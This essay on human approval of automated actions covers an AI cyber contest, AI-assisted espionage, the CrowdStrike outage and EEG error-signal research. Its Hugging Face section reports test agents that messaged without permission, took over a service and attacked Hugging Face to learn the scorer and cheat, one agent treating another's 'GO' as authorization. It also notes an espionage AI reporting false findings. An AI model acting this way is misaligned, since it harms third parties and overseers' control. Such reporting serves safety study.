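The 2016 systems worked on simplified programs written for an artificial computer design, as *ATLANTIS* (2025) explains. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software of the kind hospitals and power companies rely on. Teams could not touch their systems after deploying them, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

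In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they submitted repairs for 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. DARPA reports similar success in both languages on the planted flaws, so performance on planted flaws may not carry over to accidental ones.

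An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* contrasted the 45 minutes with the 491 days that healthcare organizations take on average to patch a flaw. But much of the 491 days presumably goes into testing a patch and installing it on equipment in use, which the contest did not require. The organizers also checked the repairs by hand afterward. Because 45 minutes is longer than the average breakout time, a repair made that quickly would usually come too late to stop the current intruder, though it would keep out the next one.

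### An espionage campaign with a few human decisions

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful of them.

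Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. They chose the target, and they approved the move from finding flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. A database theft took two to six hours of AI work and 5 to 20 minutes of a person's time.

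The attackers could stay involved at these points because they had no deadline. If an attacker takes ten minutes to approve the next step, the intrusion usually just ends ten minutes later, but a defender who takes ten minutes to approve a response gives the intruder ten more minutes inside the network.

The attackers also had good reason to check the AI's work, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret.

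Anthropic can see only what people do with its own model, so the human share may have been larger if the operators also worked with other tools. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that some security specialists doubted the figure. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to have approved each request.

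### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were being tested on how well they could exploit software flaws, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products.

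*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the agents' conduct. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

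OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that many of these agents already had the answers they needed. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found the answers, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages, and cases of agents using the internet without permission |
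| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to the test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
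| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts another investigation |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are probably investigating the same attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days after the break-in began, and OpenAI took another four days to recognize the agents as its own. OpenAI made the connection when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

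OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test at any point in the two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, but the people in charge of security did not understand what the messages between agents meant. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly points to warning signs that OpenAI missed. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

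OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on this test. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That comparison favors the system, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using knowledge of what the agents did.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with detecting an attack on the company, which spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company dates the first hostile action to July 9 and the last to July 13, after its staff had cut off network access.

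AI also helped Hugging Face analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job the company says would usually take days. Commercial AI services blocked the analysis because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used a freely available model on their own computers. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they did not always do so before.

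An approval step offers no protection if the program accepts approval from anyone. In one exchange resembling human approval, an agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued.

The METR investigators took no payment, but they relied on records that OpenAI provided and did not examine its safeguards or response. Information about dates and decisions inside OpenAI therefore comes mainly from the company.

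OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have stopped the June test, which continued while staff did not fully understand what they were seeing. Thirty minutes is slightly longer than the average criminal breakout time in CrowdStrike's figures, and OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically.

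### The update that disabled 8.5 million computers

A defense can also do more damage than an intruder. CrowdStrike's monitoring program runs in the most protected part of Windows and loads as the computer starts, which makes it hard for malicious software to switch off. But a fault in a program running there can crash the whole machine.

At 4:09 a.m. Greenwich time on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a new file of detection rules. One rule required a 21st piece of data, but the monitoring program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing item from memory it had no access to, and Windows crashed.

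Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines but more than a hundred times as many as the Slammer worm infected. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Those that had received it crashed each time they started, usually before they could download the corrected version. A technician generally had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file. Many had encrypted disks, which required a long recovery key, and some companies stored those keys on servers that had crashed too.

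If 20,000 of a company's computers failed and each took ten minutes to repair, fifty technicians would each have to work about 67 hours to fix them all. CrowdStrike reported that 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again by July 25, six days after the update.

An isolated laptop stays connected to the security server, so one command can release it. The crashed computers had lost that connection, so CrowdStrike could not repair them remotely.

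People had written the rules and decided to release them, as they had with Knight Capital's faulty software. A program that checked new files also contained an error and passed the faulty file. CrowdStrike then sent it to all its customers at once, because it used such files to respond quickly to new kinds of attack. The company has since begun to release them in stages and give customers more control over when to install them. If the first stage had contained 1 percent of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have failed before the file went to the rest.

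### Arguments over human approval

Security practitioners who favor automatic responses mainly cite speed. OpenAI warns that groups of agents can search for weaknesses in many places at once, without the limits on attention that slow a human attacker. Anthropic advises security teams to experiment with using AI to detect and respond to threats. Both companies sell AI, so they benefit if others follow this advice, but the weekend attack on Hugging Face supports their case by showing that intruders can strike outside office hours.

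Approval can also become a formality. An analyst who receives hundreds of requests a night may start approving all of them, much as the Patriot crews accepted their computer's classifications.

One reason to keep human approval is that automatic defenses can act on false alarms. If an accountant's late-night login from another country looks suspicious, an analyst can phone her and learn that she is working there. Attackers can also turn automatic defenses against their owners, for instance by entering wrong passwords until the system locks out the entire staff. Isolating one machine may warn an intruder who controls several others, so investigators sometimes watch without intervening until they know how far the intrusion has spread.

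Some of this disagreement comes down to costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, L the extra loss if a genuine intruder stays connected while a person decides, and c the cost of isolating a machine by mistake. Isolating at once is cheaper on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + L)

Suppose waiting for an analyst would cost $100,000 if the alarm is genuine. Isolating a laptop by mistake costs $200, so the program should act even if the alarm has only a 0.2 percent chance of being genuine. If the machine is a server whose interruption costs $50,000, the program should act only if that chance is above 33 percent. A company whose analysts answer within two minutes loses less by waiting than one whose analysts are asleep, so it can reserve more decisions for people.

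By this calculation, OpenAI should have paused its test in June even if staff thought the alarm was probably harmless. Staff would have lost some research time, but they could have restarted the test later.

The formula treats each machine separately, so it doesn't account for a mistake like CrowdStrike's. If a bad rule isolates 10,000 laptops at once, the damage is far more than 10,000 times $200, because the company can no longer operate and the people who could lift the blocks may have lost their own connections. A company can limit this risk by letting the program isolate, say, 20 machines an hour on its own and requiring a person to approve any more. But if a real attack spreads faster than that, the program has to wait for approval before it can isolate the remaining machines.

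## Error-related brain potentials as a veto on machine actions

An analyst who wants to stop a security program from isolating a server, or a Patriot operator who wants to abort an interceptor, has to press a button. The brain responds to the machine's mistake before the hand moves, and electrodes on the scalp can record part of this response, called the error-related potential (ErrP). A computer that recognized an ErrP as it happened could stop the machine before the person pressed anything.

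Researchers who use error-related brain potentials to veto machine actions have mostly worked with robots. So far their computers have misclassified many of the signals, and in one of the main experiments the computer took longer than a person needs to press a button.

### How the brain responds to an error

Researchers first described the ErrP in the early 1990s. According to *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026), the voltage over the front and center of the scalp typically dips about 80 ms after someone makes a wrong choice. A larger rise follows farther back on the head, 200 to 500 ms after the mistake.

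Eighty milliseconds is too short for the person to have seen the result, since even recognizing an animal in a photograph takes about 150 ms. Presumably the brain registers that the hand's movement differs from the intended one.

The brain responds later to a machine's mistake than to the person's own, because the person has to see it first. Much of the research on this later response builds on work that Pierre Ferrez and José Millán published from 2005 onward. They studied people using brain-computer interfaces, which might move a cursor left or right when the user imagines moving a hand. These interfaces often make errors, and the user's brain responds when the cursor starts moving the wrong way. Ferrez and Millán used that response to let the interface correct itself. *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* (Yasuhara and Nambu, 2025) summarizes the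 response Ferrez and Millán found as a rise about 200 ms after the cursor moves, a dip at 250 ms and another rise at 320 ms.

An ErrP is very small. *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) reports an experiment in which the average response peaked at about 8 millionths of a volt. Other brain activity, eye blinks and muscle tension can easily hide a signal of that size. Researchers find it by averaging many trials, which partly cancels out random noise. Averaging 100 trials reduces that noise to a tenth.

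A veto cannot wait for 100 repetitions. It depends on *single-trial decoding*, which means classifying one brain response as it occurs.

### Correcting a robot arm

*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an error-related potential (ErrP) could correct a robot mid-movement. The 12 volunteers had no training for the task. Each sat half a meter from Baxter, a robot with a screen for a face, while a light marked one of two targets as correct. Baxter moved its arm sideways toward one target, which showed its choice, and then reached forward. If the computer detected an ErrP after the sideways movement, Baxter switched to the other target and its screen showed an embarrassed expression.

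Seven volunteers only watched the robot. The other five took part in closed-loop sessions, in which they saw their brain signals change what the robot did. The team left out one of the five because he had been meditating, so the closed-loop results come from four people.

A switch under Baxter's arm registered when the arm lifted off the table. The computer then recorded 800 ms of EEG from 48 electrodes. It filtered out very slow and very fast signals and subtracted the average of all electrodes from each one to remove shared noise. It then kept only the signals from nine electrodes over the center of the head, where the ErrP is strongest and blinks interfere less.

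The next step reduced the recording to 199 numbers, called features. These described how the signals from the nine electrodes varied together and how closely the signals resembled the person's average responses to correct and wrong moves in earlier trials. The classifier, a formula fitted to those earlier trials, multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results to get a score.

A score above a threshold counted as an ErrP. The team chose the threshold that minimized

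cost = √(0.7 × (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 × (1 − specificity)²)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong moves the computer flags, and specificity is the share of correct moves it leaves alone. Suppose one threshold gives a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 80 percent, and another gives 80 and 60 percent. The first has a penalty of 0.35 and the second 0.28, so the computer would use the second. The team gave missed errors more weight because a robot's mistake can injure someone.

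Everything after the recording took 10 to 30 ms. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and, as a measure of chance, its accuracy after the researchers shuffled the trial labels.

| What the classifier had to detect | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter's first choice is wrong (closed loop) | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| Baxter's first choice is wrong (volunteer only watches) | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Baxter then does the opposite of what the volunteer wants (all cases) | 74.0% | 58.2% |
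| The same, only after a correct first choice | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| The same, only after a wrong first choice | 83.5% | 73.2% |

These figures come from analyses run after the sessions, when the computer could train on all of a person's data. It performed worse while controlling the robot.

The researchers had programmed Baxter to choose correctly in 70 percent of the closed-loop trials. A classifier that was right 64 percent of the time would have lowered that rate, because it would have reversed more correct choices than wrong ones. It still did better than flagging about a third of the moves at random, which would have lowered the robot's success to 56 percent. Its threshold also allowed extra false alarms in order to catch more errors.

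Volunteers' brain signals were strongest when the computer wrongly flagged a correct move and the robot, Baxter, turned away from the right target. The average response to these secondary errors was about twice as large as the response to Baxter's own errors. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues suggest that people reacted more strongly because they were taking an active part and expected the robot to obey. The team found the secondary-error signals useful in later analysis but had not yet used them to control the robot.

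### Slower than a button

Recording and processing the brain signal together took 810 to 830 ms from the start of the arm's movement. An average choice reaction takes 550 ms, so a person pressing a button would probably have corrected Baxter about a quarter of a second sooner and, judging by the letter task, made far fewer mistakes.

*Human in the collaborative loop* (Pilacinski, Christ and colleagues, 2024) argues that the brain responds to a mistake faster than a person can press a button, because people can recognize a mistake in less than 100 ms. That figure fits mistakes people make themselves better than mistakes they see a robot make, and it leaves out the time a computer needs to record and interpret the brain's response.

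In principle, a system could be faster than Baxter's. If a computer classified the response right after the peak at 320 ms and took 20 ms to do so, the veto would take 340 ms, about 210 ms less than a button press. This would save more than the 100 ms of hand movement because the ErrP may appear before the person has finished deciding what to do. But a shorter recording contains less of the response, so it would probably reduce accuracy. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment with an assembly robot in which a 250 ms stretch of EEG worked best, although the computer analyzed it afterward and did not control the robot.

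Besides speed, another reason to want such a system is that it requires neither hands nor voice. A factory worker holding a part in place with both hands cannot reach for a button, and may not want to shout over the machinery.

A more basic weakness, as Pilacinski and colleagues acknowledge, is that an ErrP comes only after the robot has made its mistake. One team they describe had the robot announce its intention first, and detected ErrPs in response to the announcement with about 78 percent accuracy. Baxter's sideways movement served the same purpose. Either way, the machine has to wait for the person before it acts, which a sorting robot can afford but a Phalanx facing a supersonic missile cannot. (Signals that precede a person's own movements can give a machine earlier notice, but they show what the person is about to do and not what the machine has done wrong.)

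### Adding hand gestures

An ErrP was enough to correct Baxter because there were only two targets, so if one was wrong the other had to be right. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018), the robot had to move a power drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. An ErrP could show that the robot had picked the wrong target, but not which of the other two was right.

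The team therefore added electrodes on the forearm to record muscle activity. When the computer detected an ErrP, the robot stopped and a light showed its current choice. The supervisor flicked a hand left or right to move the light to another target. If the computer missed the ErrP, the supervisor could still interrupt the robot with a gesture at any time. Seven untrained people supervised the robot this way. The EEG classifier was trained on data from three other people, so new supervisors did not have to calibrate it.

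Achanccaray and colleagues report that the robot reached the correct target 97.3 percent of the time, compared with the 70 percent it would have achieved alone. But detection of error-related potentials averaged only about 54 percent accuracy in a test with two participants. Gesture recognition, tested on three people, was correct 65.8 percent of the time for the left and 85.2 percent for the right.

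None of those rates comes close to 97.3 percent. The supervisors could do better because the light showed them whether the computer had recognized the gesture, and they could gesture again if it hadn't. The robot resumed only after 3.5 seconds without a gesture. Most of the improvement probably came from the gestures and that waiting time, and little from the brain signal. A hand gesture is also a muscle movement, so it is no faster than pressing a button.

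### Bored and busy supervisors

The two Baxter systems were fairly typical. Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies that used ErrPs in work shared between people and robots, all in laboratories. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 percent. The tasks and measures varied too much to rank the systems by accuracy, but even the system with the highest reported figure misclassified about one response in eight.

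ErrPs would probably be harder to detect outside a laboratory. In one of the 13 studies, people controlled a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic. When the sums were harder, their ErrPs after unexpected stops were smaller, which suggests that they were less aware of the errors. In another study, people helped a robot navigate a large virtual maze, and the robot went the wrong way in 30 percent of trials. Some participants became bored in the second half, and their ErrPs shrank too.

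Boredom is hard to avoid in supervisory control, so the ErrP may be weakest in the operators who are slowest to reach for the button.

Physical work can also interfere with detecting error-related potentials. Yasuhara and Nambu asked 25 people to balance a ball on a board with both hands while trying to move a cursor with imagined hand movements. Their brain signals did not control the cursor, which went the wrong way in 30 percent of trials. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50 percent for guessing) was 67.6 percent without a ball, 67.0 percent with a light rubber ball and 61.3 percent with a heavy metal one.

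The average ErrP hardly changed between these conditions, and the differences among the three figures could be due to chance. The clearest drop came when a classifier trained on recordings without a ball was tested on recordings with the heavy one, where it reached only 60.7 percent. A classifier calibrated only during quiet periods may therefore become less reliable when the operator is busy.

### Errors without a known starting time

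Baxter's switch signaled to the computer exactly when to look for an ErrP. Early research generally relied on such a cue, according to *Feel Your Reach*, an overview of a project on controlling artificial arms. But a machine in ordinary use gives no signal when it makes a mistake, so the computer has to search the EEG continuously.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues tried this with 15 people who steered a robot arm toward a target by moving a hand on a table. In 30 percent of trials, the arm stopped at an unpredictable point and rose 5 cm. Every 18 ms, the computer examined the latest 450 ms of EEG. If two stretches in a row looked enough like a response to an error, the person regained control of the arm.

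The system detected 70 percent of the errors. It raised at least one false alarm in 13.2 percent of the trials without an error, which lasted two seconds on average. At that rate, a supervisor watching a robot that made no mistakes would stop it about four times a minute.

The team hid these false alarms from the participants to keep the experiment running smoothly. In actual use, each one would have interrupted the robot, and the interruption might have set off another ErrP.

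The detections were not especially fast either. The classifier had learned to recognize activity from 300 to 750 ms after an error, so a typical detection would take about three quarters of a second. The 70 percent also includes any detections later in the trial. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, the same group has since shown that continuous detection works in people with spinal cord injuries, who might use it to correct an assistive robot.

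Errors that develop slowly are even harder to detect. Yasuhara and Nambu cite a virtual reality experiment in which participants either saw an object vanish suddenly or learned only at the end that the task had failed. The sudden loss produced a clearer ErrP that was easier to classify. Knight Capital's unwanted position grew gradually, without any single moment that looked wrong.

### Rare errors and false vetoes

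In most of the 13 robot studies, the researchers made the robot fail in 20 to 35 percent of trials to collect enough ErrPs. A machine that failed this often in service would soon be withdrawn. When errors are rare, most detections are false alarms, even if the classifier is just as good.

Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions, 1 percent of them wrong, and a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 percent. Of the 10 wrong actions, it stops 8. Of the 990 correct actions, it leaves 792 alone and stops 198. It therefore produces 206 vetoes, and only about one in 26 is right. In general,

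share of vetoes that are right = (s × e) / (s × e + (1 − c) × (1 − e))

where e is the share of actions that are wrong, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The table applies this to the same classifier at different error rates.

| Actions that are wrong | Correct vetoes per 1,000 actions | False vetoes per 1,000 actions | Share of vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
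| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 200 | 0.4% |

If the machine errs 1 percent of the time, the specificity would have to be about 99.2 percent for half of the vetoes to be right. Patriot's software had a similar problem in Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles. With a brain-signal veto, the false alarms would come from the system meant to correct the machine.

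With 198 false vetoes for 8 correct ones, the system is worth having only if missing an error does at least 25 times as much harm as stopping a correct action. A robot handling glass vials of a dangerous virus might meet that condition, because a false veto would delay it by a few seconds, while a dropped vial could kill someone. A missile battery would not, because a false veto could let a real missile through.

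The secondary errors in the Baxter experiment suggest a partial remedy. If the machine showed that it had stopped, the person's brain response to a false veto could cancel that veto. If this second check were also right 80 percent of the time, it would cancel 158 of the 198 false vetoes, leaving 40, but it would also cancel one or two of the 8 correct ones. About one in seven of the remaining vetoes would then be correct. The second check would take about another 800 ms, so it would work only if the machine could still carry out the action after that delay.

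Machine errors still seem to evoke the signal when they are rare. In *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025) had people try to steer a snake through a computer game with imagined hand movements. The snake turned the wrong way only 5 percent of the time, yet the 21 people whose data were analyzed still produced a clear average ErrP. However, nobody in these studies watched a machine that failed as rarely as once a month.

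### What an ErrP leaves out

A person who presses a stop button usually knows what they are objecting to. An ErrP carries much less information.

The ErrP does not identify the error. An operator watching eight robots would produce much the same response whichever one went wrong, and the error might even be the operator's own. Yasuhara and Nambu discarded every trial in which the ball rolled out of its area, because the ErrP could have been a response to that instead of to the cursor. Operators in a control room cannot exclude ambiguous events in this way.

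The signal also does not reliably show how serious an error is. A 2023 paper by Iwane and colleagues, cited by Yasuhara and Nambu, reports that ErrPs reflect the magnitude of an error, so a computer might be able to tell a large deviation from a small one. But the size of a deviation does not always match the harm it causes. When the Citigroup trader typed 58 million into the wrong box, the mistake looked minor on the screen.

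The biggest limitation is that an ErrP depends on what the person expected, so it can follow a movement that is correct but surprising. In one study that Achanccaray and colleagues review, people guided a robot arm by its end and sometimes brought it to a position from which it could not move freely in every direction. The control program then had to change how the arm moved, which produced ErrPs. The researchers linked these ErrPs to a lack of predictability, and the participants preferred the more predictable control method.

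An error-related potential (ErrP) can be absent when the machine is badly wrong. The soldiers who fired on Nathan White's F/A-18 believed that a missile was coming, so they would probably have produced no ErrP when the interceptor launched. If the computer had correctly refused to fire, they might well have produced one, and a system that acted on it would have overruled the computer and fired.

Because the response is involuntary, it takes no effort, but the person also cannot withhold it on second thought. Someone who is briefly alarmed by a machine's decision and then sees the reason for it has already sent the veto. A designer who wanted people to confirm the veto would have to give them time and a way to do so, such as the hand gestures in the drilling experiment.

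### Using ErrPs to train a robot

A signal that is too weak for a veto can still help train a robot, because the training program can gather many responses before it changes the robot's behavior. Suppose a classifier is right 70 percent of the time and someone watches the robot make the same move nine times. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the majority of its nine classifications will be right about 90 percent of the time. With 25 viewings, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time.

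Delay also matters less if the computer logs the robot's moves, because a second later it can still match each ErrP to the move that caused it.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favors the actions that earn more. Good reward rules are hard to write. If a robot arm is rewarded only for finishing the whole task, it may never succeed by accident and so never learn. Programmers can add rewards for partial progress, but they have to design them separately for each task. Error-related potentials (ErrPs) could supply some of this guidance while a person only watches.

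*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. A classifier estimated the probability p that an EEG recording contained an ErrP, and the program received 1 − p as part of its reward. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts. It never succeeded when it was rewarded only for finishing and penalized for collisions, and it succeeded 54 percent of the time with detailed rewards written by the researchers. The classifiers were right 70 to 90 percent of the time for most people.

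During training, however, the computer replayed EEG from an earlier experiment in which 12 people had watched a real robot, not the simulated arm. The paper does not explain how the software matched each recorded response to the simulated arm's actions. If the match was poor, the ErrPs added little more than noise, and the improvement must have come from something else. If the software picked recordings according to whether the arm was doing well, it was already judging the arm without a human.

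A later study by some of the same researchers, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, replayed the same recordings and varied how much they counted. The reward was now

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where α is the weight of the brain signal. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, a probable error costs the program 0.09. Under the earlier formula, the same response would still have earned it a small positive reward.

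The arm succeeded in 22 percent of attempts without the brain signal, 37 percent with α at 0.3, and 14 percent with α at 0.5. Too much weight seems to have made the arm overly cautious, since it also had the fewest collisions at 0.5. The earlier study got its best results at the highest weight it tried, 0.7. The different formulas may explain the difference, but results also varied widely between runs, so neither study establishes the right weight.

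Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues used ErrPs to train an interface instead of a robot. Their program learned to tell from the EEG whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand. It received a reward of 1 if its guess produced no ErrP and 0 if it did. On a public set of recordings from nine people, it did reasonably well for seven and hardly better than guessing for two. But the researchers assumed perfect ErrP detection and used the known answers in place of measured ErrPs, so their results show what the method could do with a better detector than anyone has built.

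In one of two experiments with live feedback in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues, people played a game in which they guessed from a small humanoid robot's gaze which of three objects it had chosen. The robot adjusted its behavior when their brain signals showed that they had guessed wrong. The share of correct guesses rose from 33 percent, the chance level, to between 70 and 90 percent within 10 to 40 trials. The computer detected the ErrPs with about 82 percent accuracy. The people were also learning to read the robot's gaze, so the ErrPs cannot account for all of the improvement.

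In the other, a robot arm learned which action a person wanted for each of several hand gestures, and could add new gestures as the person introduced them. The computer detected ErrPs with about 87 percent accuracy, the highest in the review. The robot learned much better from people whose ErrPs the computer detected more accurately, with correlations of about 0.87 to 0.97. Training can average out a noisy signal, but the noise slows the robot's learning, so someone has to watch it for longer.

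## Reading an intention before the body moves

An ErrP appears only after a person has noticed a mistake. Before the person can then press a stop button, the brain has to prepare the movement, and this preparation produces its own signals. A computer that recognized these signals could send the stop command before the hand or foot moved.

The clearest measurements of how much time this saves come from drivers making emergency stops. The best-supported figure is about 130 ms.

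### Emergency stops in a simulator

Stefan Haufe and his team in Berlin published the first of these experiments in 2011. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by the same group (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), describes the setup. Eighteen people drove a simulated car at 100 km/h, 20 meters behind a computer-controlled car, which is a gap of only 0.7 seconds. Every 20 to 40 seconds the car in front braked hard, and the driver had to brake immediately to avoid hitting it.

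According to TU Berlin's description of the data, each person drove for three 45-minute blocks. The team recorded EEG from 59 places on the scalp, electrical activity from muscles in the right leg, and the positions of the pedals.

The drivers took 660 ms on average to brake. During that time the EEG showed three overlapping signals. The first came from the back of the head, in response to the flashing brake lights. The second was a later rise in voltage that reflected the judgment that the lights mattered. The third was the *readiness potential*, a slow negative shift in voltage that builds as the brain prepares a movement, in this case a leg movement.

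The team then compared two programs that tried to detect an emergency stop, one using all the signals and the other using only the positions of the accelerator and brake pedals. The brain and muscle signals made detection more accurate between about 200 and 1,000 ms after the brake lights came on. They allowed a simulated assistance system to detect the stop about 130 ms earlier. At 100 km/h, braking 130 ms sooner would shorten the stopping distance by about 3.6 meters.

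Haufe explains in *Put the brakes on using your brain power* (2011) that the 130 ms is an average over all the alarm thresholds the system could have used. He adds that most of the gain came from the EEG rather than the leg muscles.

At its best setting, the system would have braked by mistake almost twice an hour, according to Science News. Real emergencies came about 120 times an hour in the simulator, so nearly all the alarms would have been right. But someone who drives an hour a day and needs one emergency stop a year would also get about 700 false stops that year. Any of these could cause a crash if another car were close behind.

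Haufe wanted to combine the brain signals with other assistance technology to prevent such mistakes. For example, the car might brake early only if its radar also detected an obstacle. However, as Scientific American's *Fast Brake* points out, some cars could already brake by themselves when their sensors detected an imminent collision. Radar can detect that the car in front is slowing down whether or not the driver has seen it. The driver's brain signals would help more when the danger is harder for a machine to recognize, such as a child who looks about to run into the road.

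Raja Parasuraman, a neuroscientist whom Science News asked to comment, also worried that drivers would rely on the system and pay less attention to the road.

### Real roads, distraction and ordinary braking

The Berlin group repeated the experiment in a real car on a closed test track, with 20 drivers. *Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving* (Haufe, Kim and colleagues, 2014) reported similar brain signals and a similar improvement in detection. The results held when the drivers also did a listening task that imitated a passenger talking.

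These drivers still knew that emergencies would come. People who are thinking about something else react later. In *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2022), 30 people drove a simulator in which pedestrians suddenly ran across the road. Drivers who were also matching arrows on the screen braked 107 ms later than usual. A memory task with spoken numbers delayed braking by 67 ms, and mentally rotating arrows delayed it by 126 ms. A system that saved 130 ms would therefore do little more than return the most distracted drivers to their normal reaction time.

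Most braking is not an emergency, and this ordinary braking is much harder to detect. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2023) had ten people make emergency stops and brake gently whenever they chose. The researchers tested how well several programs could recognize each kind of braking before the pedal moved.

The best program for predicting emergency stops had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94 at 200 ms before braking. This means it had a 94% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen emergency than to a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Its F1 score, which combines the share of emergencies it found with the share of its alarms that were right, was only 0.65. If those two shares were equal, the program would have missed about a third of the emergencies, and about a third of its alarms would have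 been false.

The F1 score is so much lower because emergencies made up only a small part of the recording. As with ErrPs, a larger share of alarms is false when real events are rare.

For gentle braking, the best F1 score at the same moment was 0.17. The voltage changes were also much smaller, about 1.8 millionths of a volt in either direction compared with 6.5 for emergency stops. The drivers moved the same foot between the same pedals in both cases, but only the emergencies began with a sudden warning. The programs may therefore have detected the drivers' alarm at the brake lights more than their intention to brake.

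This matters for someone who supervises a machine, because an operator who slowly concludes that a program has gone wrong is more like a driver who brakes gently for a junction than one who sees brake lights flash 20 meters ahead.

### The claim of 600 milliseconds

Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, report that their system could detect braking about 600 ms before it happened, with 91 percent accuracy. That would be more than four times the time saved in Berlin and shorten the stopping distance at 100 km/h by almost 17 meters.

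Ten people drove a simulated truck while wearing a headset with eight electrodes. When a pedestrian or an animal suddenly crossed the road, the drivers took 880 ms on average to brake. A motion sensor on the foot recorded when they braked.

The program had to learn from examples which EEG came before braking, so the researchers had to decide how long before the foot movement to start labeling EEG as "braking intention". They cut the recordings into overlapping one-second stretches, gave that label to the stretches from the last 200 ms before the movement, trained the program and measured how well it did. They repeated this with 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 ms. The program did best on average with 600 ms, and the researchers concluded that the brain's response began about 600 ms before braking.

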